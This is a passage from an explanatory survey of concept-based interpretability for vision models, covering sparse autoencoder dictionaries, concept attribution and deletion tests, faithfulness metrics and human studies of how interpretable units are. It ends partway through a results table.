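A dictionary of patches can contain "beak" and a dictionary of whole images can contain "bird", but neither shows that the two belong together. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, train one SAE of each kind and learn a table $C$ that connects them. They pool the strengths of each patch entry over the image to get $\bar{z}_L$, then predict the strengths of the whole-image entries:

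$$z_G \approx \text{relu}(C\,\bar{z}_L + b)$$

The entries of $C$ are nonnegative and mostly zero, so each whole-image concept depends on only a few local ones. If the row for "bird" has 0.6 for "head" and 0.5 for "wing", an image with pooled strengths of 4 for "head" and 2 for "wing" gets a predicted "bird" strength of 0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.4, leaving out the offset.

Benou and Riklin Raviv first train the two SAEs separately, then freeze both and learn $C$. Finally, they alternate between updating $C$ and adjusting the patch dictionary so that it better predicts the whole-image strengths.

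The links were tested with CLIP and ImageNet images that have outlined parts for 11 broad categories, such as birds. Each category and each part was matched to the entry that fit it best, to check whether $C$ connected the right pairs. $C$ was then compared with a count of how often two entries are active in the same image.

| Links from | Correct links among those found | Share of true links found |
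|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | 83% | 63% |
| Learned table | 90% | 89% |

These figures are for BatchTopK. With ordinary top-k SAEs, the learned table still found more of the true links, but only 65% against 58%. Much of the gain with BatchTopK comes from the final training stage, without which the table found 68% of the links. That stage trains the patch entries to predict the whole-image entries, so some of the links may come from this training rather than from structure already in CLIP. A link also shows only that certain parts predict "bird", and CLIP may compute its whole-image vector in some other way.

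The patch entries followed the outlines of labelled parts more closely than an earlier patch SAE's entries did, with a location score of 49.1 against 32.2. A common automatic method for naming entries compares their activity with descriptions of whole images, so it may label a licence plate detector "car". Benou and Riklin Raviv compare patches with words instead, and the 32 participants in their survey preferred the resulting names.

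### Tests on labelled birds and everyday scenes

Klotz and colleagues tested how well SAE dictionaries cover the concepts people care about, which a few striking examples can't show. They used two labelled collections, one of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as "striped breast" and "cone-shaped bill", and one of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE on the classification tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries.

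They counted an entry as present in an image whenever its strength was above zero, and compared this with the labels using F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the number of detections plus the number of images with the label. If 100 images are labeled as showing a striped breast and an entry is active on 80 images, 60 of them correctly, its F1 is 120/180, or 0.67.

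A concept may be spread across several entries, so Klotz and colleagues also built small groups of entries. Their procedure picks the best entry, removes the images it accounts for, and looks for another entry that matches the rest. If a second entry is active on 30 further images, 25 of which show striped breasts, the pair has an F1 of 170/210, or 0.81. Groups of up to three consistently did better than the best single entry. When the procedure could use up to 20 entries, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer.

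All the SAEs performed well below linear classifiers trained on the labels, so the vectors contain more information about these attributes than the dictionary entries capture. An analyst with labelled examples of stripes will probably get a better detector by training a classifier, as with a concept activation vector, than by searching a dictionary.

Results varied widely between attributes. For "cone-shaped bill", all four images with the strongest activation were correct. For "striped breast", the images looked right, but one was clearly mislabeled, so noisy labels can make a good entry look worse. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four were correct. Among the everyday scenes, the best entry for "sports ball" returned four tennis pictures, one without a visible ball.

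The tennis entry shows why a match with labels isn't enough. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as turning a bird's plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. An entry matched to an attribute should switch on when the attribute is added and off when it is removed. If entries switch on correctly in a net 40% of pairs and off correctly in a net 30%, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

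Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. The clearest case was the top-k SAE on CLIP's bird vectors, whose match with the labels rose up to 2,048 entries while its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. With DINOv2 the decline was milder, and one type of SAE kept improving. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

That advice may not apply to dictionaries trained on patches. Some of the best dictionary sizes for birds, 256 and 512 entries, are smaller than the number of units in CLIP's vectors, so these dictionaries did not require superposition. The bird collection also has only about 6,000 training images, each represented by one vector. Two types of SAE reconstructed new bird images less accurately as the dictionary grew, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

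Entries matched to attributes that the image edits were not meant to change still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Some of the switching may come from image generation errors, since they estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check contain errors.

### Quality scores that disagree

Most image collections have no attribute labels, so researchers rely on scores that don't need them. Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether these scores agree. They trained three types of SAE on patch vectors from three vision transformers and three image collections, which gave 27 combinations.

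They also adapted an automated interpretability score from research on language models. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over an image. A language model receives the captions and the activation strength in each cell for five images that strongly activate an entry, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then uses this explanation to predict the strengths in ten other images, five with strong activation and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

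The table gives averages over the nine combinations for each type.

| Type of SAE | Active entries per patch | Variation explained | Monosemanticity score | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier with penalty | about 6,100 | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| Top-k | about 2,400 | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time | 100 | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

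All three types rebuild the vectors about equally well. Matching pursuit ranks last on the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate an entry are, but first on the automated score. Across all 27 combinations, neither score correlated strongly with any other measure. Only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, and two of those correlations ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicts.

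The way Chiaburu and colleagues calculate monosemanticity may explain part of the conflict. They add up the similarity of each pair of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the entry, and divide by the total number of pairs in the collection. An entry that is fully active on 10 nearly identical images out of 1,000 gets at most 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. An entry that is active on every image scores far higher. The measure therefore gives low scores to selective entries, which a sparse dictionary is supposed to have.

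Two of the three types were also hardly sparse, with 2,400 or more active entries for a vector of at most 768 numbers. Training with that many active entries puts little pressure on each one to represent a single recurring pattern. Klotz and colleagues allowed 32 in most of their tests. The top-k SAE's low scores are therefore weak evidence against sparser SAEs.

A comparison with human performance gives the automated score only modest support. Sixteen participants did the same two tasks as the language model for the "water" and "branches" entries. The language model and the participants tended to predict well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62, but this is based on 14 images and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score can also result from a poor caption rather than a confusing entry.

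### Random baselines and repeated training

Some scores can't be used to tell a trained SAE from an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE, whose weights were still random, and with random strengths. The monosemanticity score hardly changed. A measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The match with labels fell clearly in both comparisons, and the response to edited images dropped almost to zero.

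Random entries also match some labels by chance, and a larger dictionary produces more of these matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

The network's own units are another useful baseline. In the final layer of DINOv2, Chiaburu and colleagues found an average automated score of 0.35 for SAE entries and 0.28 for single units, but the units scored slightly higher on monosemanticity. In earlier layers, they had to leave out most of the 200 units they examined because the actual and predicted strengths were all zero, so those comparisons provide little evidence.

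A more basic problem is that a second training run can produce a different dictionary, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Training starts from random weights, and many dictionaries may rebuild the vectors almost equally well. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of a curve as a point on a circle. Eight entries at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on fit the circle exactly as well as eight at 20°, 65°, 110° and so on. Two runs could therefore find different "curve detectors" in the same network.

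*Archetypal SAE* responds by restricting the directions. Each entry has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors $a_j$:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

A relaxed version allows a small deviation from this average. The restriction rules out directions far from anything the network produces, which leaves fewer dictionaries that training can produce. The relaxed version recovered the rabbit's ears, body, face and paws.

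Ordinary entries lie far from the data. In Chiaburu and colleagues' dictionaries, the average cosine between an entry and the nearest patch vector was only 0.13 to 0.41. This need not be a fault, because a patch vector can combine several patterns. If it is the sum of three equally strong perpendicular patterns, each pattern's correct direction has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ with it, and with more patterns the cosine is lower.

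For the same reason, the archetypal restriction can prevent an autoencoder from separating concepts that occur together. If all striped patches also contain fur, so does every weighted average of them, and only the relaxed version can move away from those averages. The restriction also doesn't determine which eight points on a circle to choose. A method can be stable and still return the same wrong direction on every run.

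### When one direction is too few

The circle of curves suggests that the problem is using single directions at all. If only one of the eight entries is active at a time, a curve halfway between two neighboring entries is 22.5° from the nearest, which reconstructs $\cos^2 22.5° \approx 85\%$ of the vector's squared length. The dictionary would need 32 entries to reconstruct at least 99% for every curve, while two perpendicular directions used together reconstruct all of them exactly.

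Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, build dictionaries from such groups, which they call blocks. A block contains $b$ directions, and its strength is the length of its list of coefficients:

$$\lVert z_g \rVert = \sqrt{z_{g1}^2 + \dots + z_{gb}^2}$$

The SAE keeps the $k$ strongest blocks and sets the others to zero. The coefficients in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The block's strength shows how much of the concept is present, and its coefficients show which version. For example, coefficients of (3, 4) and (4, −3) both give a strength of 5, but they could represent curves facing different ways.

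Fel and colleagues recovered InceptionV1's whole family of curves with one 16-dimensional block. The block stayed active as they rotated an artificial curve through 360°, and its contribution traced a closed loop. About 59% of the variation lay in a plane where the loop goes round once. Another 18% lay in a plane where it goes round twice, so a curve and the same curve turned by 180° land on the same point in that plane. This could explain why some of the original units respond to both orientations.

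Given this result, the additional detectors Gorton found are real patterns in the layer but may be slices of one continuous structure rather than separate features. If so, their number would depend on the size of the dictionary.

Textures and parts can vary continuously too. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, one block covers a range from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets, and images generated for points along this range change smoothly from one to the other. Another block covers a rabbit's face, with the nose and eyes in different regions.

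Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks describe DINOv3 better in general by counting the bits needed to record an activation vector with a fixed level of error. Blocks need fewer bits to identify the active directions because one label covers several of them. Choosing any 3 of 12 directions takes 7.8 bits, since there are 220 combinations, while choosing one of four blocks of three takes 2 bits. But recording each extra coefficient inside a block also takes bits. The total was lowest with two to four directions per block, and it was lower than for single directions at every dictionary size tested.

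The stable rank measures how many dimensions a block uses. It is the total of the block's squared coefficients divided by the amount along the strongest direction. If the squared coefficients add up to 4, 2 and 2 along three perpendicular directions, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions.

Maps from blocks of four were also roughly five times smoother than maps from single directions when 64 of either were active at a time. Some of this difference may arise because 64 blocks of four can use 256 coefficients rather than 64. The bit count accounts for this, so it is better evidence for blocks.

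In the most direct check, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, under an artificial sun whose position they controlled. They searched the dictionary for blocks that varied with the light and found one that followed brightness and one that followed cast shadows, regardless of the object. Searching thousands of blocks will produce some good matches by chance, but a chance match would be unlikely to follow the measured brightness at every height of the sun.

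Blocks may not be the right shape for every concept. *Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that a patch vector is a sum of several mixtures, each combining a few landmarks. A landmark might be rabbit in a mixture of animals, brown in a mixture of colours or fluffy in a mixture of textures. A concept would then be a bounded region around a landmark. On this view, moving along the direction for "fluffy" makes a patch fluffier only up to a point, because the network has no corresponding activity beyond the landmark.

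## Which recovered concepts does the model use, and where in the image?

A dictionary entry can help rebuild an activation vector without affecting the classifier's answer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass. "Grass" may account for much of the layer's activity, yet the network might recognise the dog just as well without it.

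### Three claims about a concept

The statement that a network "uses stripes" can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The layer holds information about stripes. | Train a classifier on the layer's activation vectors and check whether it detects stripes in new images. |
| The zebra score is sensitive to stripes. | Move the activations slightly along the direction for stripes and measure how fast the score changes, as TCAV does. |
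| Removing stripes changes the prediction. | Delete stripes from the activations, run the remaining layers and compare the results. |

The first two claims can hold without the third. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to the label, and the network classified every test image correctly. Yet a linear classifier could decode colour from the activations, and TCAV found a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV counts only their signs.

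Schrouff and colleagues therefore apply integrated gradients to the concept. They add up the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the actual activation vector $a$. With a black image as the baseline, colour scored close to zero, and orientation scored about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. If the baseline is instead the same vector with an amount $\lambda$ of the concept's direction $v$ taken away, the score becomes

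$$h(a) - h(a - \lambda v)$$

where $h$ computes the class score from the activations. This is the result of a removal test. Adding up all the small changes along the path gives the total change, so a steep slope that soon levels off no longer looks important.

The difference also matters for ordinary photographs. Linear classifiers decoded the ball, jersey, floor and hoop of a basketball game from the last layer of an EfficientNet with about 99% accuracy, the players' perceived gender with 94% and their perceived race with 75%. TCAV gave all four game concepts a score of 1, gender 0.85 and race 0.91. The ball had the highest integrated score, followed by the hoop, then the floor and jersey, while gender and race scored no better than chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. ACE ranked jerseys ahead of the ball, though in a different network.

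Removing a concept can lower the score without changing the answer. Achtibat and colleagues switched off, one after another, the 20 filters that contributed most to the watermark in their photograph of a safe. The watermark had helped the network recognise the safe, but it could still do so without the watermark.

### Attributing the score to concepts instead of pixels

Attribution methods don't need pixels. They need only a list of input numbers and a function that turns them into a score. Fel and colleagues write the activation vector as a sum of directions $v_i$ with strengths $u_i$, and pass the sum through the remaining layers $g$:

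$$a \approx \sum_i u_i v_i, \qquad y = g\Big(\sum_i u_i v_i\Big)$$

The strengths are now the inputs, and a method that scored thousands of pixels can score a handful of concepts.

In the earlier example, the direction for stripes was (2, 1, 0) and the direction for grass was (0, 1, 2). A patch with two units of stripes and one unit of grass has the activation vector (4, 3, 2). With the earlier weights of 1, 1 and −1, each unit of stripes adds 3 to the zebra score and each unit of grass subtracts 1, so the score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

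Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the concept's strength, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 for stripes and 1 × (−1) = −1 for grass. Removing each concept gives the same numbers. Without stripes, the vector is (0, 1, 2) and the score falls by 6, from 5 to −1. Without grass, the vector is (4, 2, 0) and the score rises by 1, from 5 to 6.

The methods disagree once the score is no longer a weighted sum. Suppose a later layer caps it at 4.

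| Method | Stripes, no cap | Grass, no cap | Stripes, cap at 4 | Grass, cap at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 6 | −1 | 4.8 | −0.8 |

Once the score is capped at 4, small changes in concept strength don't affect it, so gradient times input gives the stripes a value of zero. Removing the stripes still lowers the score from 4 to −1. Removing the grass changes nothing, because the score is already at the cap. Integrated gradients raises both strengths together from zero and adds up their effects until the score reaches 4, 80% of the way. Its two values add up to the score of 4, while the removal effects add up to 5.

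In this framework, TCAV's sensitivity is the plain gradient with respect to a concept's strength, and CRAFT's Sobol index is another attribution method. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more. To compare the methods, they deleted concepts from most to least important and recorded how fast the class score fell. They also did the reverse, adding concepts to an empty vector.

Four methods provably give the best possible ranking of concepts if only a weighted sum follows the layer: gradient times input, integrated gradients, removing one concept at a time, and RISE, which averages over random removals. Each concept then makes a fixed contribution to the score, so deleting the largest contributions first must lower the score fastest. The plain gradient has no such guarantee because it ignores how much of a concept is present. For example, if a patch contains 0.1 units of stripes that each add 3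 to the score and 2 units of fur that each add 1, the gradient ranks stripes first, although they contribute only 0.3 and fur contributes 2.

This proof concerns only the order of the concepts and doesn't show how much of the network they cover. Deletion starts from the rebuilt activation vector, so it can't reveal what the concepts left out. In a late layer of ResNet-50, non-negative matrix factorisation left a relative error of 0.57, so the missing part was more than half as long as the original vector.

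Scores for single images can also explain mistakes. Fel and colleagues recorded which concept contributed most to each image that a ResNet-50 classified as a lemon. In 90% of these images, it was the texture of the peel. This concept also led the network to label an orange "lemon", because the two fruits have similar peel. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. It also labeled a cathedral roof "lemon" because the roof was shaped like a lemon wedge.

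### Heatmaps for one concept

Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, divides an ordinary heatmap among concepts. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each unit $i$ below it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to the input of unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total input. If a unit with a relevance of 8 gets 3 of its input from one unit and 1 from another, they receive 6 and 2.

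To map one concept, the program sets the relevance of every other channel in a chosen layer to zero, then propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. Each backward step is linear, so the maps for all the channels in that layer add up to the ordinary heatmap.

For the northern flicker, the maps for two "dots" channels covered the torso, and the map for a channel representing elongated dots and stripes covered the wings. The maps for "red spot" and "black eyes" were both on the head, where the ordinary heatmap did not separate the two concepts. The "red spot" channel also contributed at a red stripe in the tail feathers, far from the head.

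Achtibat and colleagues name the channels by looking at images in which a channel contributed strongly to a prediction, rather than images that strongly activated it. For the watermark, the most strongly activating images suggested white strokes in general, while the most relevant ones showed written characters. One of these channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the watermark's influence could make the network worse at recognising other classes.

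Most of these maps treat a single channel as a concept, which brings back the problem of polysemantic units. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that it generally takes a set of filters to encode a concept, and they examined a set of four in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons or keys. For a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted in favour of the class and one for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, the pattern was nearly reversed. Merging the four into one "buttons" concept because they respond to the same places would have hidden a distinction that the network uses.

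De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start from a named concept instead. They compute its pattern-based CAV, the difference between two average activations, and average it over all positions. This gives one weight $p_i$ for each feature map $F_i$. The concept's map is

$$M = \text{relu}\Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big)$$

The map shows where the layer responds to the concept and is the same for every class. A second calculation estimates how much the concept contributes to one class. It applies integrated gradients to the feature maps, weights the positive attributions by how closely each feature map matches the concept, and sums them where $M$ is high.

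For example, suppose that at one position on a golf ball two feature maps have attributions of 4 and 1. If "dimples" weights them 1 and 0.2, its score is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. If "spherical" weights them 0.1 and 1, its score is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The two concepts have different scores at this position, where an ordinary heatmap would show one bright spot. The scores add up to 5.6, more than the feature maps' total attribution of 5, because the concepts share feature maps. De Santis and colleagues warn against adding such scores.

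A network labelled a photograph of an ox "dalmatian", and the method attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted". A heatmap highlighting the ox's hide could not have shown whether the network was responding to the spots or to the shape of the body beneath them.

De Santis and colleagues also tested the scores with a variant of the caption experiment. They trained five networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, adding coloured letter tags to a different share of the images for each network, from 0% to 100%. They then put the wrong tags on the test images, which lowered accuracy if a network relied on the tags. The new scores followed these results closely, while TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags.

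One network, trained only on images with tags, unexpectedly learned to label anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra and to ignore the "Z". The method correctly gave the "Z" a score near zero. But an absent tag produces little activity to attribute, so it is hard to tell from such scores that the network used the tag's absence as evidence.

Visual-TCAV works only for convolutional networks, because a transformer's attention can move information between patches. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) addresses this by tracing an activation back to the pixels that caused it, which produces a map called an instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF).

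In a convolutional network, they split the activation vector $v$ at one position into contributions $c_i$ from positions in the layer below. Each position's share is

$$\mu_i = \frac{c_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and the contributions are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. Repeating this calculation layer by layer leads back to the pixels. For transformers, the method uses a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention.

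For sparse autoencoder entries in CLIP, the maps often highlighted different parts of the image from those where the entry was most active. An entry labelled "despair" was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, but its iERF highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. For "knight armour", the most active patches didn't make the meaning clear, but the iERFs covered the armour's metallic texture and structure.

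Kim, Han and Kwak tested the maps by adding patches to a blank image, starting with those the iERF ranked highest. In most layers, this restored the entry's activation faster than starting with the patches where the entry was most active. Highlighting a transformer's active patches, as analysts often do to find parts, can therefore mark the wrong area of the image.

An iERF shows which pixels support a concept, but not whether the class score depends on that concept. To measure this, Kim, Han and Kwak attribute concepts in later layers to concepts in earlier ones, and the class score to concepts in the last layer. In a photograph of a house finch against a grey background, red covered little of the image, but the concept "red" in an early layer contributed to "bird chest" in a later one and strongly affected the class score. A heatmap highlighting the chest would not have separated the colour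 from the body part.

### What deletion does to the activations

Removing a concept is the most direct test of whether the model uses it, but removal can disturb more than that concept. A common method is to project the activation vector on the concept's direction and subtract the result. For the patch (4, 3, 2), this subtracts 2.2 times the stripe direction and leaves (−0.4, 0.8, 2), when it should leave the grass, (0, 1, 2). The projection also removes some of the grass, because the two directions overlap, and it produces a negative response. A layer that ends in a rectifier never has negative responses, so the next layer gets an input unlike any it received in training.

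Setting the strength of stripes to zero in the sum avoids both errors here. But it can still create combinations that don't appear in any photograph, such as an animal with a zebra's mane, legs and outline but no pattern on its coat. If the zebra score then falls, the cause may be the missing stripes or the strange combination.

*Concepts Are Distributions* (2026) tests a model that describes images in words. When a general average direction was removed from the image patches that covered an object, the object disappeared from the caption in 86.0% of cases, but only 14.1% of the rest of the caption survived. Removing a random direction of the same size made the object disappear in only 0.7% of cases, so the model was not simply sensitive to any change. A direction specific to the object's region gave the best balance between removing the object and keeping the rest of the caption.

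Controls can separate some of these effects. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares deleting a chosen entry with deleting a random one, and with passing the activations through the autoencoder without deleting anything. The last control matters because the autoencoder itself can distort the activations. In six of the eight ResNet-50 layers that Kim, Han and Kwak tested, the autoencoder's error was larger than the original activation vector, so replacing the vector with zeros would have been more accurate.

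*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) distinguishes removing a concept from adding a tiny amount of it. Adding a tiny amount stays close to real activations, but it measures only sensitivity and may miss a concept the network relies on. Removal is a stronger test, but it may cause damage that misrepresents how much the network relies on the concept.

### Can the concepts reproduce the class scores?

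Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion as a measure of faithfulness because it is unclear how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and because the edited activations may fall outside the range where the network behaves predictably. They object to ACE's grey patches, CRAFT's zeroed strengths and HU-MCD's masks.

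Their alternative, called SURF, leaves the image and its activations unchanged. It asks whether the explanation is enough to calculate the network's output. For each class $i$, it multiplies the strength $P_{ik}$ of each concept by the concept's importance $\alpha_{ik}$ and adds up the products:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, P_{ik}$$

A reader who sees the strengths and importances could do this sum. SURF then compares the result with the network's scores. One measure is the average error across all class scores. The other converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a value from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the explanation gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second measure is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

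Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF and two earlier measures with explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation used the weights of the network's own last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. A good measure should give a worse score at each step.

The measure from ICE rebuilds the activation vector and runs the original last layer, so it never uses the importances and gave a perfect score to the explanation with random importances. The measure from ConceptSHAP, another method for finding concepts, trains an extra network with a million parameters to rebuild the vector. In one version, it matched the classifier's top answer 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 98% with the random one. Only SURF behaved as expected, with probability errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883.

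They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object, with five concepts for each class.

| Method | Average score error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
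| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but Kumar and Ahuja don't consider even its explanations faithful. On a task with face attributes, MCD did best, getting 96.6% of attributes correct, while the autoencoder got 81.9%. On a task of estimating age from faces, the autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by an average of 3.67 years, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6.

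CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as that of a random explanation, yet CRAFT picks the network's top class 90.6% of the time and the random explanation only 1.3%. Probability error may be too harsh a measure here, because CRAFT's Sobol indices have no sign and are therefore unsuitable as weights in a sum. If the resulting class scores are too close together, the probabilities spread over all 101 classes even when the classes are ranked correctly. But a reader who sees these indices next to the concepts may well treat them as weights.

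Kumar and Ahuja say the errors also arise because most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts fit other images badly. Directions learned from zebra images may describe a zebra well but give a meaningless zebra score for a teapot. SURF counts this error because it compares the scores for all classes, but the error may not matter to someone who only wants to know why the model called a zebra a zebra.

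Adding concepts didn't reliably improve faithfulness. Only MCD and HU-MCD, which give each concept several directions, improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful with few concepts and MCD with many. SURF applies only to the last layer, where a weighted sum can in principle reproduce the network exactly. It can't test concepts in the middle layers, where people recognised the most texture units.

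### Editing a feature and redrawing the image

A faithful list of concepts is of little use if the concepts are misnamed. Two sparse autoencoder entries can be active on the same feathers even though one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) distinguish such entries in *From Activation to Intervention* by changing their strengths and turning the edited activations back into images.

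The obvious way to edit an entry is to change its strength and let the autoencoder rebuild the vector, but this adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the edit. Gu and colleagues keep the original patch vector $h$ and add only the intended change:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

Here $z_k$ is the entry's strength and $w_k$ is its direction. A $\gamma$ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the entry's contribution and 2 doubles it. They edit only the patches that account for most of the entry's activity. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from patch vectors, then generates an image from the edited vectors.

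The photographs that activated one entry most strongly showed birds with pale tails, often in flight. The entry might have represented the tail's colour, the bird's pose or the prominence of the tail. Increasing the entry's strength turned the tail feathers bright white, which suggests that it represented the colour.

To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.6 Terra which of two similar photographs activates an entry more. They tested 1,000 entries for each combination of four image collections and two vision transformers. When GPT-5.6 Terra already had examples of strong and weak activation, adding the edited pictures improved its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of the eight combinations and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. Adding examples of weak activation helped much more. For bird photographs and DINOv3, those examples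 raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%, and the edited pictures then raised it to 74.8%.

These edits clarify what an entry represents, but they don't measure its effect on a class score. They also depend on the network that generates the pictures, which may add details of its own. Gu and colleagues therefore fed the edited pictures back into the vision transformer. For entries learned from patches, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

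Entries learned from the classification token did better, at 87.0%. That token has no location in the image, so Gu and colleagues trace each of its entries back to a set of patch entries and edit those together. When they followed the raw gradient instead, the pictures collapsed and the target entry stopped responding as intended once the edit exceeded about 1% of the size of the patch vectors. With combined patch entries, the response kept growing for edits up to about 20%. One likely reason is that the patch entries come from patterns that recur in real images, so combining them keeps the edited activations closer to those that real images produce.

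## Do people understand concepts better than units or heatmaps?

Gu and colleagues asked a language model which of two photographs activates a dictionary entry more. Researchers had earlier given people the same kind of task, first to measure how well they understand single units and later to compare units with directions. The task tests whether people can recognise a pattern. Someone who can may still be unable to predict the classifier's answer, so other experiments ask people to predict it.

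### Recognising what a unit responds to

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed the task for InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine contrast images from the other end of its activation range. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activates the unit.

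People were right 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% when a program had generated them to maximise the activation. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They did reasonably well both in early layers, where the reference images tended to share stripes, colours or textures, and in later layers, where the images tended to share objects or parts of objects. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

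Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 online workers. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network, and none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

These scores depend on extreme examples. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks they tested. With generated reference images, it fell almost to chance. The activations tapered off smoothly, so there was no obvious reason for the unit to behave differently just below the top. People had learned what kind of image activates a unit most strongly, but they understood much less about its other responses.

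### Units against directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the task to compare units with directions. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 129 to 133 successfully completed each. They chose 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16, across many layers, and matched each unit with a direction in the same layer.

To find the direction, they took the 300 images that most strongly activate the unit and used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations for those images into ten directions. They kept the one that was most often the strongest of the ten. They did not pick the direction with the most influence on the class score, because they hadn't chosen the units that way. They also avoided a random pick, which might have captured only noise.

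Each participant did 40 trials with either units or directions. If a unit responds to both apples and sports scenes, its nine reference images may show a mixture, making it hard to tell what a new photograph should have in common with them. A direction that captures only the apples should make the choice easier.

The contrast images in the first experiment could help participants rule out a photograph without knowing what the unit responded to. In one trial, for example, those images made it clear that the unit was not a monkey detector. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrast images from the same ImageNet classes as the reference images, or from related classes where necessary. The third experiment repeated this design with VGG-16.

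| Experiment | Units | Directions | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 | 22% |
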